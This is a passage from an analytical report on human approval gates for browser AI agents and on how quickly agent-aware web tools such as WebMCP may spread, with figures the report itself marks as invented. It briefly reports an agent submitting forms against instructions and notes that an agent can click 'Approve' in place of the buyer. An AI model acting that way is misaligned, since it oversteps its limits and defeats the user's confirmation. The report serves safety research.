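People were much better at noticing a visible mismatch than a hidden condition. When a site added an extra item to the basket, 70 per cent of participants working alone noticed and corrected it. When the site put important information where people were unlikely to look, only 20 per cent of those working alone and 33 per cent of supervisors avoided the problem. A user might therefore catch a booking for the wrong evening but miss a no-show fee, unless the gate's question mentions the fee.

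### Indirect evidence from programmers

Research on coding agents is less directly relevant, because reading code takes more skill than checking the date of a booking. But it helps show whether a run of good results makes people less careful, which the browser studies didn't test.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A mistaken click at an approval gate is often similarly hard to notice, because nothing on the page looks broken.

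In two other tasks, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. When a hidden defect came right after such a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may undo this. The 1 in 11 result is weak evidence because it comes from six people. If the effect is real, users may often miss mistakes at a gate where only one question in 40 concerns a mistake.

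Participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in their first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51 per cent in the other three. The feedback may have helped, though practice could also explain the improvement. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill in Python did, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. By analogy, someone who knows how a tax return works may be better at catching an agent's error on one than someone who has delegated many restaurant bookings.

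Programmers don't rely only on approving individual actions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result. A browser user can do some of the same. For example, the clinic patient could have named the physiotherapy appointment in her request, which would have left no ambiguity for a gate to detect.

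### From these studies to a real approval gate

Multiplying the software's recall by the users' detection rate gives a rough estimate of the share of irreversible mistakes a gate would stop. With the trained WebGuard model's recall of 67 per cent on new kinds of site and the programmers' detection rate of 39 per cent, the estimate is about 26 per cent. With the best figures, 90 per cent recall on familiar kinds of site and 65 per cent detection with the best summary, it is about 59 per cent. The inputs come from different tasks and people, so neither result is a forecast, but they show that a gate with good software can still let many mistakes through.

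Real users could do better than the people in these studies. Participants were checking tasks that researchers had mostly chosen, whereas the clinic patient knows which appointment she waited four months for. "Cancel Thursday's specialist appointment?" is also much easier to answer than whether an aquarium calculation is right. d could be well above 65 per cent for mistakes that a short question makes obvious.

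But users could also do worse than the participants, who knew they were in a study and often had several minutes for each decision. Someone who gets the same question on a phone while boarding a train may give it two seconds, particularly after approving 30 harmless actions that week. It is hard to say which difference matters more. Current models also ask more sensible questions than older ones when they can see that a request is ambiguous. This should mean fewer mistakes reach the gate, without making users any better at noticing the rest.

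### The data that would settle it

Agent developers are best placed to measure, in real use, how many irreversible steps go ahead without the user being asked to confirm and how many mistaken actions users approve. These measurements would resolve most of the uncertainty about how reliably software and users catch irreversible steps.

For the first measurement, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of whole tasks and mark the irreversible steps themselves, because a log of the gate's questions leaves out every step the gate failed to recognise. If they found 300 irreversible steps and the gate had asked about all of them, the developer could be about 95 per cent confident that the gate misses fewer than 1 per cent. At 20 irreversible steps per 1,000 clicks, finding 300 would mean reviewing about 15,000 clicks. The reviewers would also need to know the rules of the services involved,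 or they would overlook the same waiting lists and no-show fees as the agent.

For the second measurement, the developer could ask users a few days later whether they had wanted what the agent did, and check their answers against cancellations, returns and corrections. This would take more data, because if one irreversible step in ten is a mistake, a sample of 300 mistakes requires about 3,000 irreversible steps, or 150,000 clicks. A popular agent could produce that many quickly. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. The most useful cases include medical bookings, private messages and tax forms, so users would have to agree to the review.

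The developer could then test the effect of frequent questions by randomly assigning users to a gate that asks them to approve more clicks or one that asks about fewer, and comparing how many mistakes each group approves. If users who are asked more often approve enough additional mistakes, asking less often would prevent more harm overall, even though the gate would miss more irreversible clicks.

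## Whether agent-aware services can spread fast enough

A clinic that holds each cancelled slot for three hours protects its own patients from a mistaken cancellation, even if neither the agent's software nor the user notices the mistake. The hold doesn't protect patients of other clinics, and agents already work on those clinics' sites too. The value of redesigned services therefore depends on how quickly the redesign spreads.

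### What "in time" means

Agent-aware services spread fast enough if agents' use of protected commit steps grows faster than their use of unprotected ones. A commit step is protected if the service has made it safe for an agent to take, for example by showing the user a preview to approve or by allowing time to undo the action. The figures below are invented.

| | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
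| Consequential actions by agents each month | 1 million | 5 million |
| Share with a protected commit step | 10% | 40% |
| Protected actions | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Unprotected actions | 900,000 | 3 million |

Protected actions grow twentyfold and unprotected ones a little more than threefold, so services are spreading in time by this definition. But the number of unprotected actions a month rises by more than two million, so agents will presumably make more irreversible mistakes. If total use grows fivefold, the number of unprotected actions falls only when their share drops from 90 per cent to below 18 per cent. Agent use can grow very quickly. At the phone company that Cequence described, the new automated traffic grew at least 190-fold in three weeks, though the weeks after a product launch are not typical.

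In April 2026 Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding advertising servers and similar domains. Fewer than 15 sites had an MCP Server Card or an API Catalog, two kinds of file that tell agents what a site can do, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Cloudflare judged the web "not very" ready for agents. This count of sites doesn't measure how well they protect against irreversible actions.

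That was a useful baseline, but it leaves out small sites such as a dentist's, which aren't among the 200,000 most visited. The count also gives a huge shop the same weight as a little-used one. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights*, which now tracks adoption of agent standards across these domains, records whether a site has adopted a standard but not how the site uses it. A site that offers agents a search box and one that offers them a careful two-step cancellation would both count as adopters of WebMCP.

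### From a browser trial to live shops

WebMCP, the draft interface through which web pages offer tools to agents, was barely used in the spring of 2026. Web Platform DX's *navigator.modelContext* put its use at about 0.000 per cent of page loads in Chrome. On 9 June, Google opened an origin trial of WebMCP in Chrome 149, according to Chrome for Developers. Websites that register for the trial can use the feature in their visitors' ordinary browsers for a limited time.

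By itself, the trial would have reached only the sites whose developers signed up. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, then switched WebMCP on for its customers. nekuda's newsletter *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* reported in July that the same ten tools had appeared on Shopify stores. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced in August that the tools were live on every shop built with Liquid, the template system behind most Shopify stores, with nothing for merchants to install. Merchants who host their own storefronts still have to update and deploy the software themselves.

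Cloudflare followed the same month with a switch in its control panel. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that Cloudflare adds one line to each page as it passes through the company's network. The line loads a script that registers tools in the visitor's browser, and the site's own code does not change.

On 25 August OpenAI added WebMCP support to the browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app, so a widely available agent could use tools on many live shops. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* notes that OpenAI initially limited the feature to certain models and excluded business and education workspaces.

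Going from a trial to default activation on a major shopping platform in under three months is fast for a web interface, and shows how quickly tools can become available. But Search Engine Journal found no figures from OpenAI or Shopify for tool calls, completed tasks, errors or purchases, so it isn't known how much agents used the tools.

### The position in December 2026

By December live products were using WebMCP, but it was still experimental. Chromestatus, Google's tracker of browser features, lists Chrome versions 149 to 156 for the trial and estimates a general release in version 157. In late November, Google's documentation still described WebMCP as a proposed standard in an origin trial and subject to change (Google, 2026). Edge's trial was due to end on 17 November, so it is over unless Microsoft extended it. Microsoft had warned developers that it might never enable the feature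 after the trial.

Support among agents is patchy too. The unofficial WebMCP guide, citing the developers' own list as of 5 November, lists ChatGPT's desktop app as supported and the Brave browser's assistant as experimental. The list doesn't include Claude or Gemini. At its I/O conference in May, Google (2026) promised that Gemini in Chrome would support WebMCP "soon". At launch, Anthropic's Chrome extension used screenshots, page structure and simulated clicks, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last*. Absence from the list is weak evidence that a product lacks support, but an agent that can't call a site's tools gets no benefit from them.

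The draft is still outside W3C's formal standards process. The makers of Safari's engine oppose it. Accounts of Mozilla's position differ. One of the draft's editors counts Mozilla as a supporter of the scripted version, Search Engine Journal reports that it is neutral, and the unofficial guide lists its position as under discussion.

### Which commit steps the defaults cover

The tools Shopify announced in August let an agent search, fill a basket and take the shopper to the checkout, but not complete a purchase. By late November, Shopify had expanded the tools, according to its *Web MCP tools* and *Carts and checkout for agents*.

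| Step on a Shopify store | August | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Search for products | Yes | Yes |
| Change or empty the basket | Yes | Yes |
| Enter delivery and payment details | No | Yes, on eligible checkouts |
| Place the order | No | Yes, on eligible checkouts, after the buyer confirms |
| Cancel an order | No, only opens the order history | No, only opens the order history |
| Delete an account | No | No |

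Default activation therefore extends to payment, but not to cancelling a placed order or deleting an account. The checkout tools also exclude purchases between businesses, checkouts embedded in other sites or mobile apps, and changes to existing orders. In those cases, Shopify tells agents to hand the checkout to the buyer.

The existing parts are well designed to prevent mistakes. If the shopper has changed the basket since the agent last read it, the tool for updating the basket changes nothing and returns the current contents. This catches the stale views that made agents fail in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The tool for placing an order waits for the buyer to confirm. For agents that run on a company's own server, Shopify recommends a different route, which usually sends the buyer to the shop's checkout to finish. A reply to Peter_Amadon in *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission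 to call complete_checkout?* confirms that proving an agent's identity with a token doesn't by itself give it permission to complete a purchase.

How much the confirmation protects the buyer depends on whether the agent can give it. The agent and the buyer share a browser tab, and Nahas points out that an agent clicking "Approve" doesn't mean a person approved. Shopify tells agents not to get around a tool by operating the page's controls, but agents don't always follow instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, submitted forms despite being instructed not to.

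Cloudflare's switch covers much less. In the preview, it offered one set of tools that reads information about where a page's images came from, and another that passes on tools from a Model Context Protocol server the site already runs. A dentist without such a server who turned on the switch would get only the image tools. The site's cancellation button would be unchanged, but the dentist would presumably count as an adopter of WebMCP.

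Even a site with its own server may lose the labels on its tools when a script copies them into the browser. Rowe's published example code copies each tool's name, description and inputs, but not any label that marks the tool as read-only or consequential. The working product may handle labels differently, but if it follows the example, a harness would get a cancellation tool without the label that marks it as consequential.

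Other platforms also started by letting agents fill a basket. storekit's *WebMCP Tools* describes restaurant ordering pages where an agent can read the menu and add items to the basket. Cloudflare's developer documentation shows a safer pattern for the last step, though only in a demonstration with a fictional hotel. The booking tool pauses until someone presses "Confirm Reservation" in the browser.

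### The case for a fast spread

The many small websites may depend on a much smaller number of software suppliers. Dentists rarely write their own booking systems, and a town council usually buys its permit portal from a company that sells the same one to other towns. If one supplier of clinic software added a three-hour hold on cancelled slots, every clinic on the current version could get it with the next update. Shopify has shown that rollout through a supplier works for shops, and its merchants didn't have to know about WebMCP.

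Sites outside such platforms can adopt the simple version of WebMCP by adding just a few attributes to an existing form. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, considers this an easy hedge for sites with well-built forms.

Coding agents could further reduce the cost of this work. An agent could go through a small site's forms in minutes, draft a description of each and test the result. The unofficial guide lists tools for this, including testing software and "agent skills", which are packaged instructions for AI agents. A business that would never pay a developer for a week's work might accept a free change suggested by its web host.

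This argument is strongest when the work is only to describe what a site already does. The clinic's form needs a name and a description, which a coding agent can write from the page. Holding a slot before texting the next patient means changing how the clinic's software works, and someone at the clinic has to decide whether three hours is too long to hold it. Coding agents therefore save much of the work of describing the form but less of the work of adding the hold. According to Chromestatus, developers may also have to duplicate functions that exist only in the visible interface, though the hope is that most tools will be thin wrappers around existing code.

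### The case for a slow one

WebMCP works only while a web page is open, so it can't help with the ledger program on an accountant's desktop or a stock-control system used through remote desktop. Old web portals could use it in principle, but many no longer have a supplier willing to change them.

Suppliers also face a technical obstacle to turning on agent tools by default. Small businesses often take bookings through another company's calendar, which appears in a frame inside their page. By default, browsers don't let a frame from another site register tools. The business has to add a permission to its page first, so the booking company can't switch the tools on for everyone. Even with that permission, OpenAI doesn't currently support tools that only embedded content provides, so ChatGPT may click through the calendar as it would in ordinary browsing.

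The growth in cloud agents creates another mismatch, because Google designed WebMCP mainly for a browser on the user's machine with a person watching. Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser run remotely. OpenAI offers site tools in its desktop app's own browser, not in Chrome. Rowe claims that Cloudflare's tools behave the same way on a laptop and in the cloud, so the mismatch seems to come more from current products than from the technology.

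Developers also have a good reason to wait, because the draft is still changing. Nabors lists functions that its editors removed or replaced within weeks in the spring of 2026, before they moved the whole interface elsewhere in the browser. Shopify warns that Chrome 153 accepts a tool's inputs only as text, and that Chrome plans to start phasing out that format in version 155. One team at Shopify can update the tools for all its shops, but a freelancer who set up a dentist's site may never go back to update it. Vercel, which makes software for building websites, leaves WebMCP off by default in an experimental storefront and advises developers to enable it only for active testing.

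Weak incentives are probably the biggest problem. Nabors contrasts Amazon, which wants to keep showing shoppers adverts, with Shopify, whose customers are merchants. Merchants mostly want the sale, so Shopify has more reason to welcome agents. The clinic has no such reason. It lost nothing when the agent cancelled the wrong appointment, because another patient took the slot within six minutes. The patient would benefit from a delay, but she doesn't choose the clinic's software.

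A business that adopts tools for agents has more reason to offer one for purchases than one for cancellations. Shopify fits this pattern, having added a tool for placing orders within about three months but none for cancelling them. The reason may be practical rather than commercial, since cancelling depends on whether the parcel has left the warehouse. Still, agents could end up with excellent tools for making purchases but have to cancel them through ordinary buttons.

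### Three earlier changes to the web

HTTPS, web accessibility and 3-D Secure card checks each required a great many websites to adopt a protection. They went at very different speeds.

| Change | Earlier position | Later position | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Under 40% of page loads, December 2015 | 81% of page loads, February 2020 | Free certificates, activation by hosting companies, browser warnings |
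| Web accessibility | 97.8% of home pages with detectable errors, 2019 | 94.8%, 2025 | Laws and lawsuits, with little pressure from browsers |
| 3-D Secure | Introduced in 2001; hundreds of millions of accounts by 2010 | Main way to meet a legal duty for online card payments in the EU, enforced widely from 2021 | Protection from fraud losses, then law |

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The page-load figures come from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began issuing free certificates in December 2015. HTTPS had been available for about 20 years by then, but certificates cost money and were tedious to install. Cloudflare switched encryption on for all its customers in 2014, and large hosting companies later did the same with Let's Encrypt's certificates. Google gave encrypted sites a small advantage in search results from 2014, and from July 2018 Chrome marked every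 unencrypted page "Not secure", a label that a shop owner who knew nothing about encryption could understand.

HTTPS is the optimists' best precedent, and even it took about four years to go from under 40 to 81 per cent once the incentives were in place. It was also an easier change, because a certificate works the same way for a bank and a dentist and a browser can check it automatically, whereas a browser can't check from outside whether a clinic will really restore a cancelled appointment.

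Accessibility is a closer match for the work involved. Someone has to give each button and field a correct description that software can use, and the next redesign can break it. W3C published its first guidelines in 1999. Two decades later, yearly tests of a million popular home pages by WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, still found errors that a program could detect on nearly all of them. Many countries have accessibility laws, but enforcement often depends on a complaint or lawsuit, and most visitors never notice the errors.

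The share of pages that fail WebAIM's test hides most of the progress, because a single missing label is enough to fail a page. The average number of errors per page fell from about 60 to 51 over the same period, even as pages grew much more complicated. But such modest improvement over six years is a poor sign for a protection that also depends on millions of sites describing their own buttons correctly.

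3-D Secure adds a check by the customer's bank to an online card payment, so it protects a commit step directly. Shops disliked it because some customers gave up when the extra page appeared. Many adopted it anyway, because the bank, rather than the shop, then usually bore the loss from a fraudulent payment. The security researchers Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson argued in 2010 that 3-D Secure was bad technology but had hundreds of millions of accounts because it got the financial incentives right, at least for banks and shops.

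The European Union then required stronger checks on most online payments from 14 September 2019. Banks and shops weren't ready, and regulators put off enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. The United Kingdom delayed enforcement until March 2022. Even a legal deadline slipped by more than a year in an industry with a few large card networks.

### Which incentives carry over

Suppliers can turn on protections against agent mistakes by default, much as hosting companies helped HTTPS spread by installing certificates for their customers. This has already begun with Shopify's rollout. It should work wherever a supplier runs the software and the same protection suits all its customers, as with a preview before a purchase.

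The "Not secure" label has no equivalent yet, but agent developers could create one. If a harness asked the user an extra question at every commit step that lacked a trustworthy preview, a badly designed site would be slower to use through an agent, and users might then prefer another restaurant or shop. This could matter to a business that competes for customers, but it would have no effect on a tax office or the only clinic with the right specialist. Search ranking doesn't help at the moment either. According to Search Engine Journal, WebMCP plays no role in ranking and matters only once an agent has reached the site.

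The liability rule behind 3-D Secure could be the strongest incentive to copy. If a shop had to cover the cost of an agent's mistaken order when it had offered no preview, and the agent's supplier had to pay when the agent had ignored one, both would gain from a safe commit step. The US rule on mistaken orders already creates a small version of this incentive, because a confirmation screen protects the seller from a buyer's claim. Before a broader rule could work, courts and legislators would have to settle who is liable for an agent's mistake, but card networks could perhaps act sooner through their contracts with shops.

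None of these incentives applies well when an agent discloses an address, sends a private message or submits a form to a government office. No card network is involved, and the losses are hard to price. Public bodies can adopt safe designs without a profit motive, but many have been subject to accessibility laws for years, and the results have been uneven.

Agent-aware shopping tools on hosted platforms may spread about as fast as HTTPS did, or faster. Adoption among other small services seems more likely to be slow, as it has been for web accessibility. These services include the clinics and permit offices where mistakes are hardest to undo, so agents' use of unprotected steps there will probably grow faster than protection for some years.

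### How much could remain unprotected

Suppose that, a few years from now, 60 per cent of the consequential actions agents take are on services with agent tools, and half of those actions have a safe commit step. These figures are invented. The share with protection from the service is

60% × 50% = 30%

so 70 per cent remain unprotected by service design. A headline figure of 60 per cent coverage would make the position look twice as good as it is.

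By the same calculation, making commit steps safe would help more than extending coverage. Raising coverage to 80 per cent with only half the commit steps safe would protect 40 per cent of actions, while keeping coverage at 60 per cent and making every commit step on those services safe would protect 60 per cent. For Shopify, adding a safe way to cancel an order might do more good than adding WebMCP to another thousand shops that use the same cautious checkout.

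Agents must also use the tools. If the safe step exists only in a WebMCP tool and half the actions come from agents that don't support WebMCP, the share of actions protected falls from 30 to 15 per cent. A delay or undo period on the service's server avoids this problem because it works however the request arrives.

Counting every action equally can also overstate the protection. Suppose that, out of 100 actions, the 60 on covered services are all purchases that would each cost £4 to put right, and the other 40 are forms and cancellations that would each cost £200. The possible losses are £240 and £8,000, or £8,240 in total. Safe commit steps on half of the purchases would protect 30 per cent of the actions but only £120, about 1.5 per cent of the possible loss. The real gap is unlikely to be so extreme, but it will be in this direction if tools continue to appear first on shops with good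 refund rights.

### What to measure instead

Agent developers could replace the invented percentages with a random sample of consequential actions from their logs, taken with users' consent. Sampling actions instead of websites would give a popular shop its proper weight and still include some dentists and desktop programs. For each action, a reviewer would record:

- whether the service offered a tool for that exact commit step
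- whether the agent used it or clicked through the ordinary page
- whether the service gave the user a preview, a delay or a way to undo the action
- how much the user and other people would have lost if the action had been a mistake

A sample of about 320 actions would be enough to estimate a share near 30 per cent to within five percentage points. Separate estimates for shops, clinics and government forms would each need about as many. Repeating the sampling every three months and counting all consequential actions would show whether protected actions were growing faster than unprotected ones.

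Some ways to measure this spread exist or are planned. The Chrome team planned to gather figures on tool use during its trial, though these would not include actions that agents take through ordinary clicks. Ora (2026), a commercial auditing service, already inspects individual tools. Its audit of OpenAI's documentation site in August listed five tools and checked whether each had labels such as read-only or destructive. Such an audit could run across thousands of sites, but it relies on what each site declares. To find out whether a commit step is safe, someone would have to place an order or cancel an appointment with a test account and then try to undo it.
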